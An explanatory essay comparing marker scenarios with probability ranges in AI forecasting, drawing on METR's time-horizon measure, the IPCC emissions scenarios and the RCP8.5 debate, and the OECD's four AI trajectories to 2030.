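# Marker scenarios and probability ranges in forecasting the course of AI

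## What is a marker scenario, and how does it differ from a probability range?

A marker scenario is a story about the future with one set of numbers, chosen to illustrate the story and not claimed to be the likeliest. The term comes from climate research, where the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used it in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000). A probability range gives the likelihood of different values of a quantity. For example, a forecaster might give even odds that the quantity ends up above one value and a 90% chance that it ends up below another. Groups that plan for artificial intelligence (AI) publish both, and the two look much alike on a chart because each appears as a few lines fanning out from the present.

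Scenario writing is much older than the AI debate. Most histories begin with Herman Kahn, who wrote stories of possible futures for the US military at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Royal Dutch Shell took the method into business in the early 1970s.

### The terms

A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, stated so that people can check it against events. It may give a single value or a probability. One event cannot refute a forecaster who gave it a 70% chance, but a long record can count against her, because about seven in ten of the events she gave a 70% chance should happen. This match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called *calibration*.

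A *storyline* describes in words how and why a future comes about. A *scenario* adds numbers to a storyline. The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report (2007) defined scenarios as "plausible descriptions, without ascribed likelihoods". One storyline can fit many sets of numbers. For example, a storyline in which a chip shortage slows AI progress fits both a small slowdown and a large one. The *marker* is the scenario that the authors choose to represent the storyline, and a *scenario set* is the handful of scenarios that they publish together.

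Scenario writers often decline to say how likely each scenario is. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five from the British Government Office for Science, places likelihoods outside its scope. The usual reason is *deep uncertainty*, which means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the right probabilities. Another reason is that the probability of a usefully detailed story coming true in every detail is close to zero, so stating it helps no one. Forecasters can sensibly assign a probability instead to a *scenario class*, meaning all the futures that fall within stated boundaries.

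A *quantile* is the value below which a given share of the probability lies. The outcome has a 10% chance of falling below the 10th percentile. The median is the 50th percentile. An 80% interval normally runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, leaving a 10% chance on either side. A *conditional forecast* gives the probabilities for one thing assuming another has happened, such as the growth of AI capability if governments restrict chip sales.

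### The running example: METR's time horizon

Marker scenarios and probability ranges both apply to a quantity, and one that AI forecasters often use is the *time horizon*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses it to measure the length of the tasks a system can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure.

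METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a collection of tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. It then runs the AI system six times on each task. Finally it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time, which one can write as

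$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h_{50})^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs and $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At $t=h_{50}$ the chance is one half, so $h_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80%, and a little algebra puts it at $h_{50}\cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$. For an imaginary system with $\beta=1$ and a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 80% horizon is three hours. Anyone who quotes a time horizon without its success rate has therefore left out something that can change the number severalfold.

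A 50% horizon is the task length at which a system succeeds about half the time on average, but its success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on METR's first task suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long a system can work unattended, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

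The tasks are also more clearly defined than most paid work. They come with full instructions, and a computer can check whether the result is correct. METR compares the systems with someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, who lacks a regular employee's background knowledge. A system with an eight-hour horizon is therefore still far from being able to do a day's work in every office job.

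METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable on its Time Horizon 1.1 task suite. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those (METR, 2026), so the far end of the curve rests on very little evidence. METR has since moved on from that suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its update of 20 November 2026, adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems did poorly on some of the open-ended tasks. For instance, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

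Even well inside the reliable region, horizon estimates change with the method. The change from METR's first suite to Time Horizon 1.1 raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. The growth rate seems more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about human completion times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

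Multiplying a time horizon by the same amount also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the curve with a more flexible method and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI systems between two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. These problems matter for scenario sets because a set that uses time horizons uses them in every story, so an error in the measure affects all the stories. A premise, starting value or measure that all the stories have in common is called a *shared assumption*.

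*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a probability range for this quantity. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 60% interval ran from about 15 hours (20th percentile) to about 40 (80th percentile). By early March she thought the forecast was much too low, because METR had already measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval on that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than her interval for a date months away. METR's interval reflected the difficulty of measuring a system that already existed, whereas hers reflected uncertainty about what would happen.

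### One planner, two briefings

Suppose a planner at a labour ministry has to decide how many programming courses to fund up to 2030. She asks what the 50% time horizon of the best AI system will be at the end of 2030. The numbers below are invented, and a working year has 2,000 hours.

Her first briefing contains three stories, each with one number.

- Chips and electricity run short. AI companies spend their effort on making existing systems cheaper, and the horizon reaches four working weeks (160 hours).
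- Investment holds up and progress continues. Software firms hire few beginners but many people who can check an AI system's work. The horizon reaches one working year (2,000 hours).
- AI systems take over most AI research and progress speeds up sharply. Two or three companies own the results, and governments race one another to get access. The horizon reaches sixteen working years (32,000 hours).

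The second briefing gives only a forecaster's median of two working years (4,000 hours) and an 80% interval from five working weeks (200 hours) to forty working years (80,000 hours).

She learns about causes from the stories. Knowing that a chip shortage could slow progress, she can watch chip deliveries and grid connections for early signs of one. She also learns about side effects, which may matter more to her decision than the horizon. The second story gives her a reason to fund courses in checking code instead of writing it, which the horizon alone would not have suggested. But she can't learn from the stories how likely each one is. If preparing for the third would use up half her budget, she needs to know whether it is a serious prospect or a remote one, and the briefing deliberately omits this. She also learns nothing about horizons between those in the stories, such as four months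 or five years, though nothing in the briefing rules them out.

The one-line briefing fills those gaps by giving a 10% chance of a horizon below five weeks and a 10% chance of one above forty years. If the forecaster hands over his full distribution, she can also look up the probability of passing any threshold that matters to her. Suppose the courses stop being worth the money once the horizon passes half a working year. The chance of that is about 72% if his distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits his three figures because each end lies a factor of 20 from the median.

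But she does not know why the horizon would be that long. A horizon of five weeks could follow from a chip shortage, an international treaty or a financial crash, and the demand for programmers would differ in each case. The forecast also leaves out who owns the systems and what happens to beginners' jobs. A conditional forecast, such as a median of six months if chip exports stop, would supply part of this, but only if somebody had thought of chip exports. She would also have to check the forecaster's calibration separately to know how far to trust the 72%.

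### Why markers are not quantiles

The markers don't depend on a forecaster's probabilities, so the planner would be mistaken to merge the two briefings and read four weeks and sixteen years as the ends of a range, with one year as the best guess. On the forecaster's curve, the three markers fall at about the 8th, 38th and 81st percentiles, so the outer two enclose about 73% of the probability, with 8% below and 19% above. A more bullish forecaster might put 40% above the same sixteen-year marker.

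This happens because the two pairs of numbers come from different rules. A forecaster sets the ends of an interval so that a stated share of probability falls outside it. Scenario writers choose their outer stories for contrast, or to stretch the reader's thinking while remaining plausible, and the method doesn't require them to estimate how much probability lies beyond those stories. Collecting more scenarios doesn't solve the problem. The IPCC plotted percentiles for published emissions scenarios but cautioned that they did not imply probability of occurrence, since many later studies may have taken a single earlier set as their reference.

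The middle marker is in the middle because the set has one scenario on either side of it. Adding a fourth scenario with a horizon of a hundred years would leave the set without a middle member, even if nobody's beliefs about 2030 had changed. The forecaster's median would stay at two years, because a median depends only on probability.

Real scenarios contain many numbers at once, and there may be no coherent future in which the median time horizon, the median unemployment rate and the median electricity price all hold together. The IPCC team found it generally impossible to build marker scenarios that matched the median or mean on every relevant characteristic. Intervals are also less likely to hold together than separately. If three quantities are independent and each has an 80% interval, the chance that all three fall inside their intervals is only about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

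The question "how likely is the chip-shortage scenario?" has no useful answer until someone specifies which futures count as that scenario. The chance of a horizon of exactly 160 hours is practically nil. On the forecaster's curve, a horizon under half a working year has a probability of about 28%, but that range includes the treaty and the crash as well as the chip-shortage marker. If the planner wants the probability of a slowdown caused by a chip shortage, she has to include the cause in the definition, and the forecaster has to make a new estimate.

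Three questions remain open between people who publish marker scenarios and people who publish probability ranges. The first is whether a planner would spend her budget better using scenarios or probabilities. The second is how to test a set of scenarios when its authors don't claim that any of them will come true and all of them may rest on the same assumption. The third is how much the choice of scenarios matters, since other authors, or the same authors using a different selection rule, might have led the planner to a different course.

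## How have marker scenarios worked in climate research?

Climate researchers have used marker scenarios since 1998. A climate model takes greenhouse gas emissions as an input, but nobody can predict a century of emissions, and a full model uses so much computing time that each research group can run only a handful of cases. Somebody therefore has to choose a few emission paths for all the groups to use. The IPCC, which assesses climate research for the world's governments, had issued sets of these paths in 1990 and 1992, and in 1996 it asked for a new set.

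### Four stories, six models, forty scenarios

More than 50 people from 18 countries wrote the IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* (2000). They began with four storylines, which differ in whether the world becomes more integrated or more divided into regions, and in whether people put economic growth or the environment first.

- **A1:** Economies grow very fast, poor countries close much of the gap with rich ones, and new technology spreads quickly. World population peaks around 2050 and falls to about 7 billion by 2100.
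- **A2:** Regions look after themselves and technology spreads slowly. Population reaches 15 billion.
- **B1:** Population follows the same course as in A1, but economies turn to services and clean technology.
- **B2:** People solve environmental problems locally. Growth is moderate and population reaches about 10 billion.

None of the stories includes new policies against climate change, because the team's terms of reference ruled them out.

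Six modelling teams then turned the storylines into numerical scenarios. Two teams were in Japan, two in the United States, one in the Netherlands and one in Austria. They used *integrated assessment models*, which calculate energy use, land use and emissions from assumptions about population, economic growth and technology. Several teams quantified each storyline, some of them more than once, producing 40 scenarios. The IPCC calls all the scenarios from one storyline a *family*. It divided the A1 family into three groups because, with such fast growth, the choice of energy technology greatly affects emissions. A1FI relies on fossil fuels, A1T mostly on other sources, and A1B on a balance of the two.

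Of the 40 scenarios, 26 are *harmonised*, which means that the teams working on a storyline used the same world population and economic growth in their models. The IPCC also defined a stricter version, *fully harmonised*, in which population stays within 5% of the marker's figure, and economic output and final energy use stay within 10%. Harmonising helps to separate causes, because if two models use the same population and growth but produce different emissions, the difference must come from technology, resources or the models themselves.

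The practice has a cost, though, and the IPCC conceded that any rule of this kind "somewhat artificially compresses uncertainty". For the other 14 scenarios the teams used their own readings of the storylines. Harmonised scenarios from the same family are not independent opinions, so the 40 scenarios amount to far fewer than 40 separate guesses about the century. (Critics later argued that the whole set also took it for granted that energy would become cleaner without climate policy.)

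### How the team picked the markers

Climate modellers wanted emission paths for the next assessment report before the full set of scenarios was ready, so in 1998 the IPCC's Bureau decided to release drafts. The team picked one harmonised scenario from each of the four families as a marker, posted the markers on a website in June 1998, and took comments until January 1999.

According to the IPCC, the team discussed how well each early version matched its story and how wide a range of emissions the four would cover together. It also considered what some modelling teams preferred, what particular models could do, and whether the four markers came from different models. The A1B marker came from a Japanese model, A2 from an American one, B1 from the Dutch one and B2 from the Austrian one. Of these criteria, only the match with the story bears on how well a marker represents its family, and none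 concerns likelihood. The team later added one illustrative scenario each for A1FI and A1T, bringing the total to six scenarios.

The markers got more checking than the other scenarios. The whole writing team examined them, outsiders commented on them, and other modelling teams tried to reproduce them. This gives researchers a good reason to use a marker, but it isn't evidence that the world will follow it.

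The IPCC assigned no probabilities to its scenarios, wrote that there was "no single most likely, 'central', or 'best-guess' scenario", and called the six groups equally sound. It also described the markers as no more and no less likely than the other scenarios. The sensible reading is that the team had not compared likelihoods at all, although taken literally the statement is a claim about probability. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider soon attacked the team's refusal to compare likelihoods, and Arnulf Grübler, a member of the team, defended it.

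The team told readers to use at least the four markers together, to add the two extra scenarios to cover the range of emissions, and never to single one out. It did not give probabilities.

### How far a family can lie from its marker

The IPCC's figures for total carbon dioxide emissions from 1990 to 2100, in billions of tonnes of carbon, show where each illustrative scenario falls among related scenarios.

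| Scenario group | Illustrative scenario | Range of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| A1FI | 2,189 | 2,127–2,538 |
| A1B (marker) | 1,499 | 1,301–2,073 |
| A1T | 1,068 | 1,049–1,113 |
| A2 (marker) | 1,862 | 1,352–1,938 |
| B1 (marker) | 983 | 772–1,390 |
| B2 (marker) | 1,164 | 1,164–1,686 |

Whether a marker scenario is typical of its family depends on the measure used. In the B2 family, the marker has the lowest total emissions of all eight scenarios. The highest total is 45% above it, a difference equal to about 87 years of fossil-fuel emissions at the 1990 rate. But the marker's fossil-fuel emissions in the year 2100 are 13.8 billion tonnes, well within the family's range of 9.3 to 23.1 billion.

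The IPCC explained why emissions differ among the B2 scenarios. One American team expected high oil and gas prices, so in its version people burn more coal and turn some of it into liquid fuel, and emissions are still climbing in 2100. Another American team's high-emission version assumes smaller gains in efficiency, less oil and gas, and more expensive solar power. In the Dutch version, emissions fall below the marker's by the end of the century. All of these fit the same story about local solutions and moderate growth. Even among the B2 scenarios that share the same population and growth assumptions, the highest total is 35% above the marker's. The marker is the mildest version of B2 in the set, so a city that builds its sea wall for the marker hasn't planned for the higher-emission versions.

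The A1 family spreads even further, with emissions in 2100 ranging from 4.3 to 37 billion tonnes. The IPCC noted that most scenarios from the other three families fall inside that range, so the four storylines overlap in their emissions. A planner who knew which storyline had come true would know a good deal about population and incomes but, if it was A1, very little about emissions.

Five of the six illustrative scenarios, all but A2, also lie in the lower half of their group's range. The selection criteria did not require this, but a reader who saw only the illustrative scenarios would expect lower emissions under most of the stories than in the full set of model runs. In its Third Assessment Report of 2001, the IPCC placed the A2 marker at the upper bound of its family and the B1 marker at the lower bound. But its own figures from the year before include an A2 scenario with higher emissions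 in 2100 than the A2 marker, and a B1 scenario with lower emissions than the B1 marker.

### The later pathways

For the next set, the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) of 2011, researchers started from the amount of warming influence instead of from stories. They picked four paths, RCP2.6, RCP4.5, RCP6.0 and RCP8.5, and named each after its *radiative forcing* in 2100. This is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences add to the climate system, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. A single modelling team produced each path, so each was in effect a marker. Climate modellers could start work on them before any storylines were written.

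The stories came back with the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five accounts of how societies might develop. Several teams quantified each one, and the modellers again chose one team's version as the marker. Researchers name each scenario by its story and its forcing level, so SSP5-8.5 combines the fifth story, in which economies grow fast on fossil fuels, with a forcing of 8.5.

These scenarios fed into the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which climate modelling groups around the world run the same experiments. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) reviews the project's sixth round and sets out the seventh. Most groups in the sixth round ran the four top-priority scenarios, and other researchers used the results far more than those from any other scenario experiments in the round. The IPCC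 built much of its 2021 report on physical climate science around these four scenarios.

The great benefit of a common set of scenarios is that readers can compare the thousands of studies that use them. If two climate models project different rainfall under SSP2-4.5, the emissions can't be the reason. A crop scientist and a hydrologist can also each use SSP2-4.5 without coordinating, and a third person can compare their results.

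A common set also makes conditional forecasts possible. Climate models can give a range of warming for a given emission path, even though nobody states how probable that path is. For example, van Vuuren and colleagues designed one of their new scenarios so that warming would have a better than 66% chance of staying below 2 °C if the world followed it. That probability covers only the climate's response to the scenario's emissions.

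The process is slow. In the sixth round, about five years passed between the emissions work and the last climate model runs, from 2015 to 2020. By the time the climate results came out, the first five years of the period being projected were over. Researchers who study the effects on farms or coasts had to start even later.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

Modellers developed RCP8.5 as a high-emissions pathway. But scientists and popular writers widely described it as business as usual, as the Canadian climate research centre PCIC (2021) points out.

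The mistake is understandable. RCP8.5 assumed no climate policy, and forcing eventually levels off or declines in the other three pathways, so RCP8.5 was the obvious choice for researchers who wanted to show what would happen without action. But emissions in a world without climate policy can still vary widely, depending on its population and the fuels it burns. None of the 40 scenarios in the set published in 2000 included new climate policies, yet their total emissions ranged from about 770 to about 2,540 billion tonnes of carbon. The IPCC had also warned in 2001 that there is no single business-as-usual path.

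In *Emissions*, a comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome and argued that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy. The baseline matters because researchers measure a policy's benefits against it. If a study compares a carbon tax with RCP8.5, and the world was never likely to follow RCP8.5, the study will credit the tax with preventing damage that probably wouldn't have happened anyway.

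The climate scientist Michael Mann objected the same day. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, linked the comment to an earlier article by Hausfather, which put warming under business as usual at about 3 °C. People usually cited a range of 3 to 5 °C from IPCC projections.

That August, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended RCP8.5 more fully in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that the pathway's total emissions agreed with the historical total to within 1%. They also judged RCP8.5 the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies, and thought its emissions in 2100 still highly plausible. They were mainly concerned with physical risk over the next few decades, and considered the pathway useful for assessing it.

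They had a good reason to look at totals, because the eventual concentration of carbon dioxide depends more on accumulated emissions than on their timing. But a match since 2005 is weak evidence about 2100. Running totals change slowly. The estimated drop in emissions during the 2020 pandemic was less than 1% of the total since 2005 in every RCP. Pathways also take decades to diverge. Among the six illustrative scenarios from 2000, A1B has the highest fossil-fuel emissions in 2020, at 12.1 billion tonnes of carbon a year, compared with 11.2 for the fossil-intensive A1FI. By 2100, A1FI emits 30.3 and A1B 13.1. Among the newer scenarios, SSP2-4.5 and SSP4-6.0 fit the recent totals much better than SSP5-8.5 does, so it is hard to use the same test to argue for the high path.

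The two sides were partly answering different questions. A harbour authority that wants to know whether its defences would survive a few bad decades can reasonably test them against RCP8.5. Defenders of the pathway also say that climate models leave out some feedbacks from living systems, which could add carbon to the air beyond what people emit. But neither point makes RCP8.5 the most likely path to 2100, and Hausfather and Peters had the stronger argument on that question.

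### The high end in the seventh round

The designers of the seventh round agreed with them. Van Vuuren and colleagues judged that the emission levels of SSP5-8.5 had become implausible, given the falling cost of renewable energy, the introduction of climate policy and recent emissions trends. They proposed seven scenarios named after their emissions: High, High-to-Low, Medium, Medium-to-Low, Low, Very Low and Low-to-Negative.

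In the High scenario, governments abandon climate policies, renewable energy costs fall more slowly, and interest in fossil fuels revives. People burn considerably more fossil fuel than today's known reserves contain, though less than geologists' estimates of total resources. Across the set, annual emissions in 2100 are at most about a third above today's, and the team expected warming by then to range from about 1.5 °C to almost 3.5 °C. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, from the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), notes that even with the lower top emission path, warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100 if the climate responds more strongly than expected.

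The team kept the markers. Modelling groups produced alternative versions of the scenarios, and the climate modellers received one version of each. The groups found that two different stories, one of rival regions (SSP3) and one of fast growth (SSP5), could lead to similarly high emissions. They used SSP3 for High, partly because adapting to climate change is harder in that world, and SSP5 for High-to-Low, because a rich and technically capable world could more believably change course after 2050. A marker's story is therefore only one of those that could lead to its emissions.

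Van Vuuren and colleagues also tried to prevent their scenarios from being misread as RCP8.5 had been. They wrote that High is not a business-as-usual scenario, and that Medium, which continues the policies of 2025, is not the most likely one. They gave no probabilities, saying that this would require subjective judgements that researchers don't widely share. Still, they said more about likelihood than the IPCC had in 2000. They count a scenario as plausible only if its likelihood is more than negligible. They also rank the scenarios roughly by likelihood, expecting those at the edges of the range to be less likely than those in the middle.

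A critic at the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, complained in *The Apocalypse Machine Rolls On* that nobody had formally assessed plausibility for an earlier draft, so outsiders couldn't know what had determined the top scenario. The published version gives reasons for the new limit but acknowledges that plausibility is a subjective judgement. To avoid double counting when other researchers add the effects of climate change later, the designers also judge plausibility as if it did no harm to economies or ecosystems. This assumption matters most in the High scenario, where the harm would be greatest. The critic has a point, because "as high as plausible" works like a quantile with no stated percentage. A reader deciding how much to spend on the worst case can't tell whether the designers saw a 10% or a 1% chance of higher emissions.

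### What carries over to AI

A marker scenario for AI in 2030 can lie at the edge of the range for its storyline, as the B2 marker did, and nobody will know unless several teams quantify the same storyline. Readers can also come to treat a high scenario as what happens if we carry on as we are, especially if every other scenario in the set includes a treaty, a pause or a shortage. AI researchers could still benefit from a common set of scenarios, as climate researchers did. If a labour economist and a security specialist both worked from the same three scenarios, a ministry could combine their findings.

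The largest difference is in how researchers get from a scenario to its consequences. Climate researchers can feed an emission path into many models that rest on the same basic physics and get back a range of warming. AI researchers have no agreed model for turning a 50% time horizon of one working year into an unemployment rate or a number of cyberattacks. When the planner at the labour ministry reads that software firms will hire few beginners at that horizon, she is relying on the judgement of whoever wrote the story. Another writer could attach a hiring boom to the same number. Agreeing on a few time horizons would therefore do less to make AI studies comparable than agreeing on emissions did for climate studies.

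AI scenarios also cover years instead of a century. The IPCC cautioned in 2000 that its modelling tools were less suitable for developments within a decade, and a set of AI scenarios that ends in 2030 covers less time than that. If a team started in 2026 and took as long as the sixth climate round, it would deliver its results in 2031, too late to be useful. But AI scenario writers can find out much sooner that they were wrong. By early March 2026, Ajeya Cotra thought the forecast she had made in January for the end of that year was too low, whereas the illustrative emission paths from 2000 were still close together 20 years into the century.

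## How do current AI scenario sets attach numbers to stories?

Most sets of AI scenarios published since 2025 either score each story on a scale, usually from 1 to 5, or extend a measured trend to a chosen date. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) does both, describing four paths for the most capable AI systems up to mid-2030. It is a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises the governments of mostly rich countries, and doesn't represent the OECD's official views. The authors also published the rules behind their extrapolations, so anyone can recalculate the markers.

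### The OECD's four stories

- **Progress Stalls:** Existing methods reach hard limits soon after 2025, and nobody finds a replacement. The best systems of 2030 are much like those of 2025, only easier to use. People still have to write detailed prompts and check the results. The authors compare this with airliners, whose speed rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.
- **Progress Slows:** The easy gains are gone and investors see lower returns. AI systems can do clearly defined jobs that take a person hours or days. The comparison is with antibiotics, which researchers discovered quickly from the 1940s to the 1960s and much more slowly afterwards.
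- **Progress Continues:** The years from 2025 to 2030 bring as much change as the five before them. AI systems complete many professional projects that take a person about a month, provided the work is entirely digital. The comparison is with computer chips, which doubled in power roughly every two years for five decades.
- **Progress Accelerates:** AI systems match or surpass people at most or all cognitive tasks, partly because AI coding assistants speed up AI research. They pursue broad goals and revise them when circumstances change. The comparison is with the cost of DNA sequencing, which fell faster than exponentially.

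The authors give reasons for and against each story. In favour of Progress Continues, they cite an estimate that developers could keep increasing computing power until 2030, when a single training run might use 10,000 times as much as the one for OpenAI's GPT-4. Against it, they point out that AI systems still can't learn continuously from experience, and that new methods may not fix this.

The four stories differ mainly in how capable the best systems become. This narrow focus came out of a meeting of the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures on 17 March 2025, summarised in OECD (2025). Michael Schönstein, one of the group's chairs, proposed four mutually exclusive scenarios, ranging from a plateau to a transformative advance, and wanted the group to assess their relative likelihood. Several experts objected that the scenarios varied only in capability, when the future would also depend on who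 controlled the leading systems, how widely people used them and how governments regulated them. Others wanted few variables, so that the scenarios would stay comparable. The group compromised by deciding to study capability first and leave the other factors for later work. Experts also questioned the proposed target year of 2035, because policymakers needed to know what might happen by 2030.

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to their published scenarios, explaining that the uncertainties make this difficult, and they say that the set is not exhaustive. The scenarios are also not mutually exclusive, because one can follow another. For example, AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau.

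The paper calls its four stories "scenario classes" but doesn't draw boundaries between them. For example, if the best system in mid-2030 can do software tasks that take a person ten days, it is unclear whether progress has slowed or continued. A forecaster would have to settle that before giving either class a probability.

They do report one result that comes close to a likelihood. When they asked experts what performance to expect in 2030, the answers matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues, although every expert considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. This gives a rough idea of the middle of the range but not of how likely Progress Accelerates is. The published interview questions don't include one about probabilities.

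### Scores from 1 to 5

The OECD had already developed nine scales for comparing AI systems with people. Each scale has five levels, and level 5 is roughly human performance. Hobbs and colleagues gave each scenario a score on every scale and labelled the scores hypothetical.

| Capability | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
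| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Metacognition here means a system's ability to monitor its own reasoning and to know what it doesn't know.

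The scores cover abilities that time horizons don't measure, such as handling objects or taking part in a conversation among several people. But they are coarse: five of the nine are the same in Progress Stalls and Progress Slows, even though the authors expect some improvement in all five under Progress Slows. The authors also use scores for the systems of late 2024 as the starting level for 2025.

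In the four main scenarios, the different abilities are assumed to keep improving at their present relative rates. Eight variants, two for each scenario, relax this assumption. In "Forgetful AI", a variant of Progress Continues, developers fail to give systems a good memory, so the score for knowledge, learning and memory is 3 instead of 4. Social interaction and problem solving also lose a point each, because both depend on remembering earlier events. "Digital-Only AI" keeps the high cognitive scores but leaves robots at their 2024 level. The two variants of Progress Accelerates are artificial general intelligence, with a 5 on every scale, and superintelligence, with scores above 5 on all but the two physical scales.

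The variants are the part of the OECD set most like the families of climate scenarios. But they change the mix of abilities and have no task lengths of their own, so readers can't tell from them how far the task lengths in a main scenario could move while its story stayed the same.

### Task lengths

The other numbers are the "indicative capabilities", which are 50% time horizons for seven kinds of task. The authors took starting values and doubling times from METR's data, then projected each time horizon to mid-2030.

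| Kind of task | Start (minutes) | Doubling time (months) | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 741 | 2.5 | 1 day | over 1 month | 1 month | over 1 month |
| Mathematics | 119 | 2.9 | 3 hours | 17 days | over 1 month | over 1 month |
| Software engineering | 137 | 7 | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | over 1 month |
| Driving without intervention | 93 | 20 | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |
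| Using a computer by sight | 1.8 | 4 | 3 minutes | 3 hours | over 1 month | over 1 month |
| Navigating websites | 2.5 | 5 | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days | over 1 month |
| Simulated robot arm | 1.8 | 6 | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days | over 1 month |

In the OECD's Progress Continues scenario for 2030, an AI system can do more than a month's work on a computer screen but only two days' work with a simulated robot arm, so anyone who quotes the scenario has to say which kind of task they mean. Hobbs and colleagues note that the seven kinds of task don't correspond directly to the nine capability scales. The scenario's score of 4 for problem solving was not calculated from its 24 days for software, and neither number can be used to check the other.

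The data for most of these tasks are thin. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR warned that any single benchmark's result was "fairly noisy" and put more trust in the overall pattern. Some of the OECD's entries are also hard to reproduce. For website navigation, a time horizon that starts at 2.5 minutes in autumn 2025 and doubles every five months would reach about four days by mid-2030, but the OECD gives 14 days. An earlier start or a rounded doubling time could explain the gap. The entry of "1 month" for science questions in the Progress Continues scenario looks like an error, since the figure for the slower scenario is "over 1 month".

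### How the software markers follow from four rules

Software engineering has the best data, and the authors chart it in an annex. They start from 137 minutes, METR's original figure for GPT-5, and a doubling time of seven months. In Progress Stalls the horizon doubles once, to 274 minutes, and stays there. For the other three scenarios, let $r$ be the length of each doubling time divided by the one before it. The time needed for $n$ doublings is then

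$$T(n)=7\,(1+r+r^2+\dots+r^{n-1})=7\,\frac{1-r^{n}}{1-r}\ \text{months}$$

or simply $7n$ months if $r=1$, and the horizon at that point is $137\times 2^{n}$ minutes. In Progress Slows each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, so $r=1.3$. In Progress Continues $r=1$, and in Progress Accelerates each doubling is 10% quicker, so $r=0.9$.

The paper doesn't give a starting month, but its figures imply one. Reaching 24 days takes eight doublings, or 56 months, and 56 months before mid-2030 is October or November 2025. The paper's evidence runs up to October 2025. With that starting date, the formula reproduces all the software markers.

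| Scenario | Doublings by mid-2030 | Horizon in minutes | Counted day and night | As working time (2,000 hours a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 1 | 274 | 4.6 hours | about half a day |
| Slows | 4.7 | 3,470 | 2.4 days | about 7 days |
| Continues | 8 | 35,072 | 24 days | 3.5 months |
| Accelerates | 15.3 | 5.4 million | 10 years | 45 years |

In Progress Slows, the first four doublings take 7, 9.1, 11.8 and 15.4 months, which uses up 43 of the 56 months. The fifth takes another 20 months, so it is still under way in mid-2030.

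In Progress Accelerates the doublings take 7, 6.3, 5.7 and 5.1 months, and so on. Because each is 10% shorter than the last, their total never exceeds a fixed limit:

$$7\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots)=\frac{7}{1-0.9}=70\ \text{months}$$

An infinite number of doublings would fit into 70 months, so the curve reaches infinity in late summer 2031. No real measurement can do that, so the rule has to fail before then. Under the rule, the horizon is already doubling every six weeks by mid-2030. Any constant percentage speed-up produces a date like this. At 30% per doubling, the limit is 23 months, or autumn 2027.

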